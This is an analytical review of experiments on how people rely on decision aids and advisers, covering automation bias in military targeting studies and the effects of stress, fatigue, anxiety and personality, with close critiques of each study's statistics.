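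Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The lower figures in each pair cover only trials in which the robot disagreed. A common summary, that accuracy fell from about 70% to 50%, therefore exaggerates the damage across the whole task. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and reverses two thirds of contradicted answers, whether right or wrong. Their accuracy on those trials is

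0.70 × 1/3 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.43.

Their accuracy stays at 70% on the other half of the trials, so it is about 57% overall. The published figures give an overall accuracy of about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

The 41% figure is slightly puzzling. If participants had started at 65% accuracy and reversed a random 67% of their contradicted answers, they would have ended at 45%. They reversed right answers less often than wrong ones, so they should have ended above 45%. To end at 41%, they would have needed an initial accuracy much higher than 65% on the contradicted trials.

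Holbrook and colleagues describe their participants as dramatically prone to overtrust, and argue that people might have inferred that something was wrong with a robot that disagreed with them half the time. That would have been difficult to infer from 12 trials. An independent aid that was right 80% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 70% of the time in 38% of trials, or four to five out of 12. The robot disagreed in about six, and nobody could reliably tell a good aid from a useless one by a difference that small.

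Following the robot was also reasonable for anyone who believed it was better at the task, as most participants in the second experiment did. On average, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If the robot had been right 80% of the time, a person with 70% accuracy would have been right in only 37% of the cases where they disagreed. Participants who believed in the robot's ability should therefore have reversed most of the answers that the robot contradicted. Their mistake was to believe in its ability without evidence.

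The experiment shows that an unproven machine can strongly influence people who are unsure of what they saw. It does not show that grave decisions make people more dependent on advice, because everyone faced the same imagined stakes. It also does not show that people deferred to the robot because it was a machine, since nobody received advice from a human. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which is some sign that they took the consequences into account.

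### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a close replica of an AI system used for military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using intelligence from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, and the researchers varied the stakes of the decisions.

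Participants approved more strikes when the information came from humans. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians or their property. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay about the results, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference, and that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He also warns against drawing firm conclusions from a single study.

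The effect of collateral damage fits the idea that people fear being blamed for trusting a machine, but a simpler explanation is that they think the machine is slightly less accurate. Suppose an officer believes that a human source is right 90% of the time and the AI system 80%. If a strike would endanger few civilians, the officer might require 75% certainty and approve it on the advice of either source. If it would endanger many, the officer might require 85% and approve it only on the advice of the human source. A small doubt about the AI system would then have no effect on low-risk strikes and a large effect on high-risk ones.

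Whether this counts as algorithm aversion therefore depends on whether the personnel had reason to think the human intelligence was better. The effect of extra information suggests that the problem was at least partly uncertainty about where the AI system's conclusions came from. According to a reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post about the study, the extra information was three pieces of source data in the second experiment. If so, the effect comes from comparing separate experiments, and other differences between them might have contributed to it.

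An approval rate also doesn't show whether the strikes were justified. Extra information could close the gap by persuading people to approve good AI recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, or by making them less suspicious of bad ones. Likewise, the absence of automation bias here means that participants did not defer to the AI system more than to human officers. They might still have accepted wrong recommendations from both. Detecting that would have required giving participants wrong advice along with the evidence to reject it.

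Reluctance to approve an AI system's targets does not necessarily mean fewer strikes. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates fifty in a day. Officers could reject most of the system's targets and still approve many more strikes than before.

Senior American officers also say they trust AI less when its use is lethal. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. In a conjoint experiment, the officers rated their trust in a series of imagined AI-enabled technologies used in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died, to estimate how each affected trust.

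Officers distinguished between AI systems instead of trusting or distrusting AI in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for systems with the highest precision and 0.59 for those with the lowest. Trust was about 0.07 higher when the system collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. Officers also preferred some human control, fewer civilian deaths and international regulation.

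These ratings resemble real decisions even less than the approvals in *Black Box Warfare* do. Each description told the officers how the system had performed, including how many civilians were killed and how much it had contributed to the mission. An operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation does not yet know the outcome. Lushenko measured which systems officers say they would trust, which may affect what the military buys, but did not measure how far officers would follow a system's advice.

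The preference for human sources may not apply when people know the adviser well. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians, with five options ranging from saving all the soldiers to saving all the civilians. They chose once without advice and again after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

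About half the cadets changed their choice after the advice, 20 of 41 with the robot and 10 of 21 with the person. The assistant then recommended the opposite priority, protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original choice. The advice contained no new facts, so it seems to have worked by drawing attention to one consideration and then another. Because reasonable people could defend several of the options, a change of mind was not necessarily an error. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

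### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues studied whether future officers use advice better than other people. In May 2025, they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. These 702 people had taken part in a 2022 survey by Horowitz and Kahn of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, Horowitz and Kahn had found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI, and that a little knowledge could be worse than none.

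Every participant did the same task, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for such conditions or as still in testing.

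| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer, adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |

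The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They also responded to what they knew about the adviser's testing. The young people in the public group did not, although people in the full sample of 9,000 did change their answers more often for the well-tested adviser. Neither group treated AI and human advisers significantly differently. The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, so here too a questionnaire would not have predicted what people did.

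Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated, and suggest that military education and training with AI may explain it. A more ordinary explanation is that the cadets were better at the task without advice. A typical member of the public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses almost nothing by accepting advice, and could reasonably hope that an extensively tested adviser was right more than 52% of the time. The advice was in fact random, so always following it would have lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for a typical member of the public and about 27 for a typical cadet. It was therefore sensible for the cadets to change their answers less often, whatever they had learned about AI.

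To allow for this, Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI in an analysis of the easier trials with wrong AI advice. They still estimated that cadets would follow the advice 8% of the time and the public 18%. But each practice score came from only five trials. If everyone in the public group had been guessing, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points, and it was actually 25. The scores were therefore a poor measure of individual ability, and adjusting for them could not remove much of the difference in ability between the groups.

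Women also made up only 28% of the cadets, compared with 57% of the public. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and may have tried harder than people answering a general survey. Most of the public took the survey before ChatGPT made AI a familiar topic. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of news about AI could have changed how people responded to AI advice. Comparing new cadets with those who had completed the training would be a better test of what West Point teaches.

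Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right AI advice in 44% of trials and the public in 45%. They call this algorithm aversion, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept right advice. These rates are probably too high. They come from 516 trials with cadets and 1,592 with the public, about as many as the design would produce if the researchers had counted every easier trial with AI advice. That count would include trials in which the AI system agreed with a person's first answer, so a cadet who was right, saw the AI system agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected right advice.

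### Why the answers differ

Part of the gap between these results comes from how the rates were calculated. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants reversed 58% or 67% of the answers that the robot contradicted, whereas the figures in the table above are shares of all trials with advice, whether or not the adviser agreed. As a share of all trials with advice, their participants changed their answers about 30% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. Elsewhere in their paper, Kahn and colleagues give higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. If those figures are right, the difference between the two sets of lay participants is fairly modest.

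Much of the remaining difference may come from how much people trusted their own evidence. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 beforehand, against about 50 for those who reversed it. People identifying aircraft could compare what they saw with a guide. The cadets had more reason to be confident than the public did, and they changed their answers less.

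At the other extreme, people who can see a situation for themselves may ignore an aid. In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had orders to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some films, labels like those from an AI system named the objects on the screen, either correctly or incorrectly. Neither kind of label significantly affected whether the cadets made the correct decision.

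In one series of films, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. Based on the published statistical model, cadets who saw the clearer version decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% when it was a camera. Most of their errors were therefore shots at people who posed no threat, and a correct label could have prevented them. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to disregard all of them. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that how much people rely on advice depends on how sure they feel, and these cadets may have felt sure when they were wrong.

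*Black Box Warfare* is compatible with Holbrook and colleagues' findings. People can prefer intelligence from humans to intelligence from an AI system and still give up their own answer when a machine disagrees, especially if they have no human adviser. Of the two studies, only *Black Box Warfare* tested the effect of higher stakes, and it found that participants were more cautious about the machine when the stakes were higher. Its participants were military personnel, so its results are more relevant to real targeting than answers from students or online workers, but it is one study of one country's forces.

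Nobody died because of a mistake in these experiments, and the participants knew that researchers would examine their choices. Another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have acted differently if nobody had been studying them. That doubt is reasonable, because being studied may make people feel accountable, and accountability made Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's students less prone to automation bias. An officer who approves dozens of targets a day and expects nobody to review most of them might check much less.

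## Stress, anxiety and fatigue in the moment

An officer who approves dozens of targets a day may also be frightened, worried or short of sleep. These states are temporary, unlike a lasting tendency to worry. *Worry at Work* (Brooks, 2013) describes state anxiety as distress or physical arousal in response to new situations and possible bad outcomes. Anyone can feel it, including a usually calm pilot in a thunderstorm. Trait anxiety is a person's general susceptibility to such feelings, and a pilot with high trait anxiety may still be calm on most flights.

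A temporary state and the matching personality trait can have opposite effects. In *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* (2024), acute stress made people worse at decisions with uncertain outcomes, but people with higher trait anxiety tended to decide better under stress. Experiments that briefly make people anxious are therefore a poor guide to how people with high trait anxiety behave.

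### Producing and measuring a state

In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) used the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines public speaking with mental arithmetic. Participants had five minutes to prepare a speech applying for their dream job, five to deliver it, and five to count down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17. Two observers in lab coats filmed them without smiling or nodding, and made them restart the count after any mistake. In a control session on another day, the same people talked about their hobbies and counted up in steps of 15 with nobody watching.

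Other researchers use frightening film clips or music to make people anxious, keep them awake to make them sleepy, or give them hours of monotonous work to make them tired and bored. They check the result with questionnaires, reaction times or bodily signs such as sweating, pupil size and levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Cortisol stays high for 40 to 60 minutes after a stressful event.

These measures often give different results. Doroc and colleagues found that people's cortisol increases correlated only weakly (0.11) with how stressed they said they felt, and not significantly with their negative emotions, pupil size or sweating. Experiments that measure stress in different ways may therefore be studying different things.

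### How stress could change the use of an aid

The usual explanation is that worry or tiredness takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. Checking several sources means remembering each reading and comparing it with the others, so the operator checks fewer of them and accepts the aid's answer instead.

According to Hockey's theory of compensatory control (1997), people under strain protect the task they consider most important by making more effort and neglecting lesser tasks. Operators who see checking the aid as part of their main task may therefore still check it as carefully under strain as they did before, or more carefully.

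If stress leads people to accept more wrong advice, it might do so by making them readier to agree with any advice or by making them worse at telling right advice from wrong. The table takes a hypothetical operator who, when rested, accepts 90% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. It shows what would happen if the operator's readiness to agree rose by half a standard deviation, or if their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong advice halved. It assumes yes-or-no decisions, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

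| | Rested | Readier to agree | Worse at telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 90% | 96% | 80% |
| Accepts wrong advice | 30% | 49% | 47% |
| Accuracy with an aid that is right 87% of the time | 87% | 90% | 76% |
| Accuracy with an aid that is right 60% of the time | 82% | 78% | 69% |
| Agreement with the 60% aid | 66% | 77% | 67% |

Acceptance of wrong advice rises to about half both when operators become readier to agree and when they become worse at telling right advice from wrong, so an experimenter who looked only at wrong advice could not distinguish the two. Greater readiness to agree is harmless or even useful if the aid is good, but poorer discrimination lowers accuracy whether or not the aid is good.

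### Stress without an aid

Doroc and colleagues at the University of Melbourne tested how stress affects people who have no decision aid. The 42 participants, mostly university students, solved 72 puzzles in each session. Each puzzle showed eight items with different weights and values, and participants had to say whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. The main analysis covers the 27 people whose cortisol clearly rose after the stress test.

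Among these people, each additional standard deviation of cortisol was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point drop in accuracy. Most of the drop came from puzzles on which they used all 40 seconds allowed, where it was 4.5 points. On the other puzzles it was 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Doroc concludes in *Stressed and rushed?* (2026), an article for general readers, that stress had little or no effect unless it was combined with time pressure.

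Performance fell partly because stressed people said "no" more often when they ran out of time. In those cases, their accuracy on puzzles with a solution was only 57%, barely better than guessing. Compared with the control session, running out of time lowered their accuracy by about 18 percentage points more on puzzles with a solution, but by about 7 points less on puzzles without one.

The role of time pressure is less certain than that of stress. Every puzzle in both sessions had a 40-second limit, so Doroc and colleagues compared puzzles on which people ran out of time with puzzles on which they did not, rather than tight limits with loose ones. People are more likely to run out of time on puzzles they find hard. The researchers also noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, and say that a new experiment should test it.

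Eye tracking gave little evidence that stressed people check fewer sources. When time ran out, stressed participants looked at slightly more of the items than in the control session, but more briefly. These differences were small and depended partly on which session came first.

If stress makes operators less accurate on their own, they should give a good aid more weight.

### A night without sleep

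In 2011, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment on tired operators using a decision aid. They trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a cabin within safe limits. When a fault occurred, the students had to find its cause and order the right repair. The aid diagnosed the fault for all of them. Half then had to order the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid carried it out if the student approved.

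Each student worked one daytime session and one from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect. Students could check each diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which then stayed visible for ten seconds. The aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly over the two sessions and then got the last one wrong.

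Seven of the 16 students who met this error in the daytime accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. At night, students also checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

How much the students checked seems to explain who caught the error. The nine daytime students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed, while the seven who accepted it had looked at 62% on average. Those seven had also checked less and less as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses. Students may therefore have become careless more because of the aid's good record than because of tiredness.

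Because of this extra care, students rated the work as more effortful at night and were slower at a side task, clicking an icon to confirm a communication link. With the more automated aid, students dealt with faults as quickly at night as by day. But when the researchers took it away at the end of the night session, those students were slower than they had been without it in the daytime. An aid that helps a tired operator can therefore leave them in more difficulty if it stops working.

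The comparison of seven errors with one is based on a single wrong diagnosis per student. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. If one more student had made the error at night, the figure would have been about 11%. The experiment is weak evidence that tiredness makes people safer, though it is good evidence against the idea that tiredness always makes them check less.

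The task also suited tired people who were willing to make an effort, because they had little else to do and could tell from the readings whether the diagnosis was right. By contrast, a tired radiologist can look at a faint shadow for longer and still not know whether the aid is right.

### Two hours with four drones

Long, monotonous work produces a different kind of fatigue. In an experiment published in 2019, researchers from the University of Central Florida, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and other institutions asked 131 psychology students to supervise four simulated drones for two hours. The students counted green diamonds on an image and, in a harder task, judged whether an aid had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones. In both tasks the aid recommended an answer, which the student had to confirm or change. Its recommendations were right 87% of the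 time for some students and 60% for others.

By the end, students reported much less energy, motivation and alertness, but no more distress than before. On the tank task, they agreed with the aid less often as time went on, especially when it was the less reliable one. The researchers had expected tired students to agree more often, to save effort. They suggest that students came to see evaluating the aid as one more task and increasingly ignored its advice. The figures are rough, because students saw only seven to nine images of each kind in each 15-minute period, and the aid's actual reliability varied slightly between periods.

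Accuracy on the tank task also suffered more when the aid was unreliable. It held up for the first 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when students could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. A lack of motivation probably contributed to the drop, since people who had simply run out of mental capacity could not have recovered so quickly.

The aid's reliability mattered most for the students who became distressed. With the less reliable aid, students who were more distressed were less accurate on the tank task, but with the more reliable aid they tended to be slightly more accurate. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection*, likewise found that high distress was harmful only when reliability was low. The two reports share several researchers and describe very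 similar set-ups, so they may concern the same students and should not count as two independent results.

These accuracy results match the "readier to agree" column in the table, in which accuracy rises with a good aid and falls with a poor one, but distress did not predict how often the Florida students agreed with the aid. With the less reliable aid, distressed students were less accurate but agreed about as often as the others. This fits the last column better and suggests that they were worse at telling which recommendations to reject. That column does not explain why distressed students did well with the more reliable aid. The researchers suggest that anxious people may make up for their anxiety with extra effort when a task is easier.

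It is also unclear whether distress caused the errors. Students reported their distress after the two hours, so struggling with a bad aid may well have caused it. Lin and colleagues found that experienced video-game players were less stressed and relied less on the unreliable aid, so skill may partly explain both distress and accuracy. Distressed students in the 2019 experiment also let more images expire without opening them, whichever aid they had, and that error doesn't involve accepting or rejecting advice.

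### Anxiety and advice from people

The clearest reported increase in dependence comes from experiments with human advisers. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) describes eight of them, and Brooks's dissertation gives the details.

In the first, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs, watched a film clip and then guessed again. Those who saw a mountain-climbing accident were more likely to ask for another participant's estimates than those who saw a documentary about fish (90% versus 72%). Among those who asked, the mean weight of advice was 0.55 after the accident and 0.39 after the fish. The advice was within 5% of the true weight, so following it more closely probably improved their guesses.

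In the second experiment, with 127 students, anxiety again increased the weight students gave to advice, but anger reduced it, so unpleasant feelings in general do not explain the effect. Gino and colleagues attribute it to confidence, since anxious people feel uncertain and angry people feel sure of themselves. In the third experiment, 79 students had three minutes for a mathematics problem that almost nobody could solve that quickly. They received a note, supposedly from an earlier participant, recommending one of five answers. Of those listening to the theme from the film *Psycho*, 68% chose that answer, compared with 41% of those listening to Handel.

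The fourth experiment tested the working-memory explanation. Participants named the colour each word was printed in, when some of the words spelled the name of a different colour. Anxiety made them worse at this, but their greater use of advice was explained by lower self-confidence rather than by this impairment. In the remaining experiments, anxious people failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or an adviser with a conflict of interest from one without. If these results are right, anxiety makes people rely more on advice and makes them worse at judging which advice to trust.

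Nobody should rely on these eight experiments until other researchers have repeated them. Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023), in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, reported to Harvard Business School on allegations of research misconduct. Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about the data behind Gino's joint papers, published answers from Brooks and Schweitzer about the eight experiments. Both said that Gino was involved in collecting the data for at least five of them, including the first three, and that they do not have the data needed to reproduce any of the results. The website has not vetted their answers, and missing data do not show that a result is false.

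Brooks's dissertation is also inconsistent in its account of the third experiment. It describes anxious students as less confident but gives them the higher average confidence score, 3.62 against 3.00. This may be a simple slip, but confidence is the variable that is supposed to explain the effect.

Even a successful replication would not show how anxious people respond to advice from a machine. They may turn to a human adviser partly for company or reassurance, which they don't get from a warning light.

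### Stress and AI advisers

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, used the Trier test to stress some participants and offered some of them money for good performance. Participants then learned to predict a pattern with two AI partners, one highly reliable and one not, which took turns advising them for ten rounds at a time. Stress and money both affected reliance on the reliable partner, and money had the stronger effect. Neither had much effect on reliance on the unreliable partner, which suggests that they did not simply change people's general willingness to follow advice. People were slowest to decide when they were stressed, had money at stake and went against the reliable partner, which suggests that they thought hard before doing so.

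Stress can also change how much people trust advice without clearly changing how much they depend on it. In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, 36 people made everyday decisions with an AI adviser under low, medium or high stress. The most stressed group trusted the adviser significantly less than the least stressed group, but the two groups' decisions did not differ significantly. A possible exception, based on interviews, is that stressed people tended to adopt the AI's advice when a decision affected others. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in decisions.

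The experiments with machines do not support the idea that stress makes people generally more dependent on advice. Sleepy students checked the aid more, bored students agreed with it less, and distressed students agreed with it about as often as calm ones. Poorer discrimination better explains the harm that distress seems to do when an aid is unreliable, but the evidence for this is a correlation in one or two groups of students and a set of experiments whose data are unavailable. The Berlin students show that even very tired people can reject wrong advice if they have time to check it and readings that prove it wrong.

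Larger experiments are possible. In *Stress and risk*, Rose (2023) tested 194 people in a preregistered experiment on stress and risky choices, publishing her plan before she collected the data. A similar experiment on decision aids would need to give both stressed and unstressed operators enough right and wrong advice to distinguish between the columns in the table.

It would also need stronger stress, although ethics limits how far researchers can go. After 20 hours awake, the Berlin students took only 16 milliseconds longer to react to a signal than in the daytime (309 versus 293). They were working a single night for 150 euros and had been told to check the aid. A nurse on a fifth night shift may regard checking a dosing aid as a minor task to drop when the ward gets busy, and Hockey's theory would then predict less checking instead of more.

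## Temperament: which operators an aid helps

Temperament means stable dispositions, such as being more anxious, careful or decisive than other operators throughout a career. Distress and fatigue, by contrast, are temporary. If temperament determined who benefits from a decision aid, employers could consider it when choosing operators, and designers could tailor aids to different personalities.

This is a claim about moderation, which means that the size or direction of an aid's effect depends on another variable, in this case a trait. To test it, researchers have to compare performance with and without the aid and see whether the difference varies with the trait. Suppose an aid changes accuracy by

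benefit = 6 − 4a

percentage points, where a is an operator's proneness to anxiety, in standard deviations above the average. An average operator gains 6 points, a calm one (a = −1) gains 10 and an anxious one (a = 1) gains 2. The benefit reaches zero at a = 1.5 and is negative beyond that. If anxiety-proneness follows a normal curve, about 7% of people are that anxious.

In this example the aid helps some people much more than others, but it harms very few. The distinction matters because an operator who gains only 2 points should still have the aid, and only those it harms would do better without it. The share of people harmed depends heavily on the slope. If the benefit fell by 3 points per standard deviation instead of 4, the aid would harm about 2% of people, and if it fell by 6 points, about 16%. Harm would be rarer still in a profession that selects calm people. If pilots were on average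 half a standard deviation calmer than the public and varied 70% as much, the aid would harm about 0.2% of them at the original slope.

A trait that predicts how well people perform with an aid does not necessarily change how much the aid helps them. Suppose calm operators are right 80% of the time alone and 88% with an aid, while anxious operators are right 68% of the time alone and 80% with it. The anxious operators gain more (12 points instead of 8), but a study that tested people only with the aid would find that they did worse, and readers might wrongly conclude that the aid suited calm people.

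Even that comparison depends on how benefit is measured. The aid removed 40% of the calm operators' errors and 38% of the anxious operators', so by this measure they benefited almost equally. A finding of harm doesn't depend on the measure in this way, because any fall in accuracy is also a rise in errors.

A trait that makes operators depend more on an aid could predict good performance in an experiment where the aid is good and bad performance in one where it is poor.

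### Helicopter pilots with a checklist

In *The Interaction of Decision Aid Usage, Training Methodology, and Personality Construct*, Schipani (2003) tested 48 US Army pilots of the Cobra attack helicopter with 500 to 12,000 hours of flying experience. The trait studied was action versus state orientation, from the psychologist Julius Kuhl. In his theory, people with an action orientation form a plan, start on it promptly and keep to it, while people with a state orientation dwell on past failures or on how they would like things to be, and hesitate or lose focus.

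Kuhl's questionnaire has 36 items, 12 each on how people react to failure, how readily they start things and whether they stay with a task. One item asks whether a person working at home would often have trouble getting started or would usually begin at once. In theory, these differences should matter most when time is short. Action-oriented people should then ignore less important information or change their strategy, while state-oriented people should just try to do everything faster. With enough time, a state orientation may help by making people more cautious and thorough.

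Schipani put the pilots into 24 pairs. Half the pairs had taken only an overview course in managing risk, and half had also done practical exercises. Half the pairs at each level of training received a printed checklist of possible risks. Each pair read the orders for three missions (a routine flight, one with a risk of fatigue and one with a risk of death in combat), listed the dangers and proposed plans to reduce them. Two experts weighted the answers by importance. A pair's score was its total for dangers multiplied by its total for plans, divided by 100.

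| | Score without checklist | Score with checklist | Minutes without | Minutes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview course only | 3.2 | 5.6 | 25.8 | 40.0 |
| Overview and exercises | 7.8 | 14.7 | 24.1 | 36.1 |

The checklist raised scores by 74% for the less trained pairs and 88% for the better trained ones. (Schipani gives 57% and 53%, but these are the scores without the checklist as percentages of the scores with it.) Both groups consulted the checklist continually, and it added 14 minutes for the less trained pairs and 12 for the better trained ones. Better trained pairs with the checklist scored about 4.5 times as high as less trained pairs without it.

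These gains look larger than they would on a simpler scale because the score multiplies dangers by plans. A pair that improved by a third on each would score about 78% higher. Multiplying also affects the comparison between levels of training, as the better trained pairs gained almost three times as many points from the checklist (6.9 versus 2.4) but the proportional gains were similar. The checklist also reminded pilots to consider weather, fatigue and inexperience, which were among the experts' scoring categories.

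Schipani used the questionnaire only to measure how alike the two pilots in each pair were, expecting similar pairs to perform better. A pair of action-oriented (decisive) pilots and a pair of state-oriented (hesitant) ones would both count as similar, so despite its title, the study did not test whether the checklist helped one type more than the other.

Similarity did not significantly predict scores or times in the analyses that included both training and the checklist, though Schipani's abstract calls it a significant predictor of performance. That claim seems to rest on analyses that controlled for only one of the two, even though similarity was correlated with both. Those analyses also appear to treat 72 scores as independent, when they came from 24 pairs that each assessed three missions.

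The experiment would have been a weak test of Kuhl's theory in any case. Pilots had an hour for each mission, and no pair needed more, so they were under little time pressure. A checklist is also a borderline decision aid, because it lists what pilots should consider but does not recommend an answer. Schipani therefore could not have tested whether hesitant pilots were more likely than decisive ones to accept wrong advice.

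### Personality and simulated drones

Later researchers have mostly used the five-factor model of personality, which describes people by their neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness (self-discipline and care). *Individual Differences in Response to Automation* (Szalma and Taylor, 2011) was the first study of how all five relate to people's responses to automation. In the experiment, 161 students watched two or four displays for threats to a simulated unmanned ground vehicle, with an aid that was right either 75% or 95% of the time.

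The number of displays affected the students more than anything else. Students high in neuroticism performed worse in some conditions and generally reported more stress and a heavier workload. Students high in any of the other four traits generally reported less stress and a lighter workload. Most of these relationships depended on at least one feature of the task. For example, students high in extraversion or agreeableness reported more worry and frustration in some conditions and less in others.

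Comparing a better aid with a worse one comes closer to testing moderation than anything in Schipani's experiment. But every student had an aid, so the results do not show whether neurotic students would have been better off without one. The uneven pattern is also hard to interpret. Traits may matter more in some tasks than in others, but an effect could also seem to come and go because small groups produce unstable estimates. If each student worked with one level of reliability and one number of displays, each combination had only about 40 students.

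Conscientiousness had the clearest effect in an experiment with simulated drones. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) asked 101 students to manage several drones, with automated support for two surveillance tasks, and varied how demanding the mission was and how much the automation did. Students tended to depend on the automation less when demands were high, and the most conscientious were especially likely to override it. The researchers had expected overloaded students to save effort by depending more on the automation, which was quite reliable.

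Conscientious people may have felt that they should take charge when a mission was demanding. Taking charge is a mistake if the automation is more accurate than they are, so a trait that employers usually value could lead to disuse of the aid.

Accounts differ on whether conscientious students performed worse as a result. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiment, associates conscientiousness with better performance when demands were higher. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, a review for the US Air Force, cite the dissertation for the opposite result, that conscientious students made less accurate decisions and missed more tasks. Both could be true of different measures, since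 the students had several tasks at once, but given the disagreement, the experiment is not proof that conscientiousness helps or hurts.

In *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems*, Yuan, Han and Sun (2025) studied complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. They gave 48 people computer tasks with automation and collected questionnaires, performance scores and recordings of brain activity. People were more prone to complacency if they were low in conscientiousness, low in agreeableness or high in openness. Neuroticism and extraversion made no significant difference.

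The result for conscientiousness fits the drone experiment, since careful people left less to the automation in both cases. The result for agreeableness is more surprising, because Brady and colleagues found that agreeable people tend to say they trust automation more, which would suggest more complacency. Perhaps agreeable people trust a system but still check it because the experimenter has asked them to. With only 48 participants, however, the result may be due to chance.

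### A disposition to trust machines

A person's general readiness to trust machines seems more likely than broad personality traits to predict how they use an aid. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested this with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator completed four sessions of about five minutes, working on four tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, which was set to be 70% or 90% reliable, and a prompt sometimes suggested doing so when their performance dropped. Unlike a decision aid, this automation carried out the task itself.

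Aviators who were more disposed to trust technology reported more trust in this automation after using it. But neither that disposition nor their trust in the automation predicted how much they used it. The task mattered much more. They chose to hand over resource management in 87% of trials and target tracking in 75%, compared with 37% for communications and 35% for monitoring the aircraft's systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busier.

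Dispositions may still matter despite these results. Every aviator did all four tasks, so Ranes and colleagues could compare the tasks within each person, but with only 17 people they could easily have missed a moderate effect of disposition. They also found no significant difference in use between 70% and 90% reliability, although an operator has good reason to use the 90% system more.

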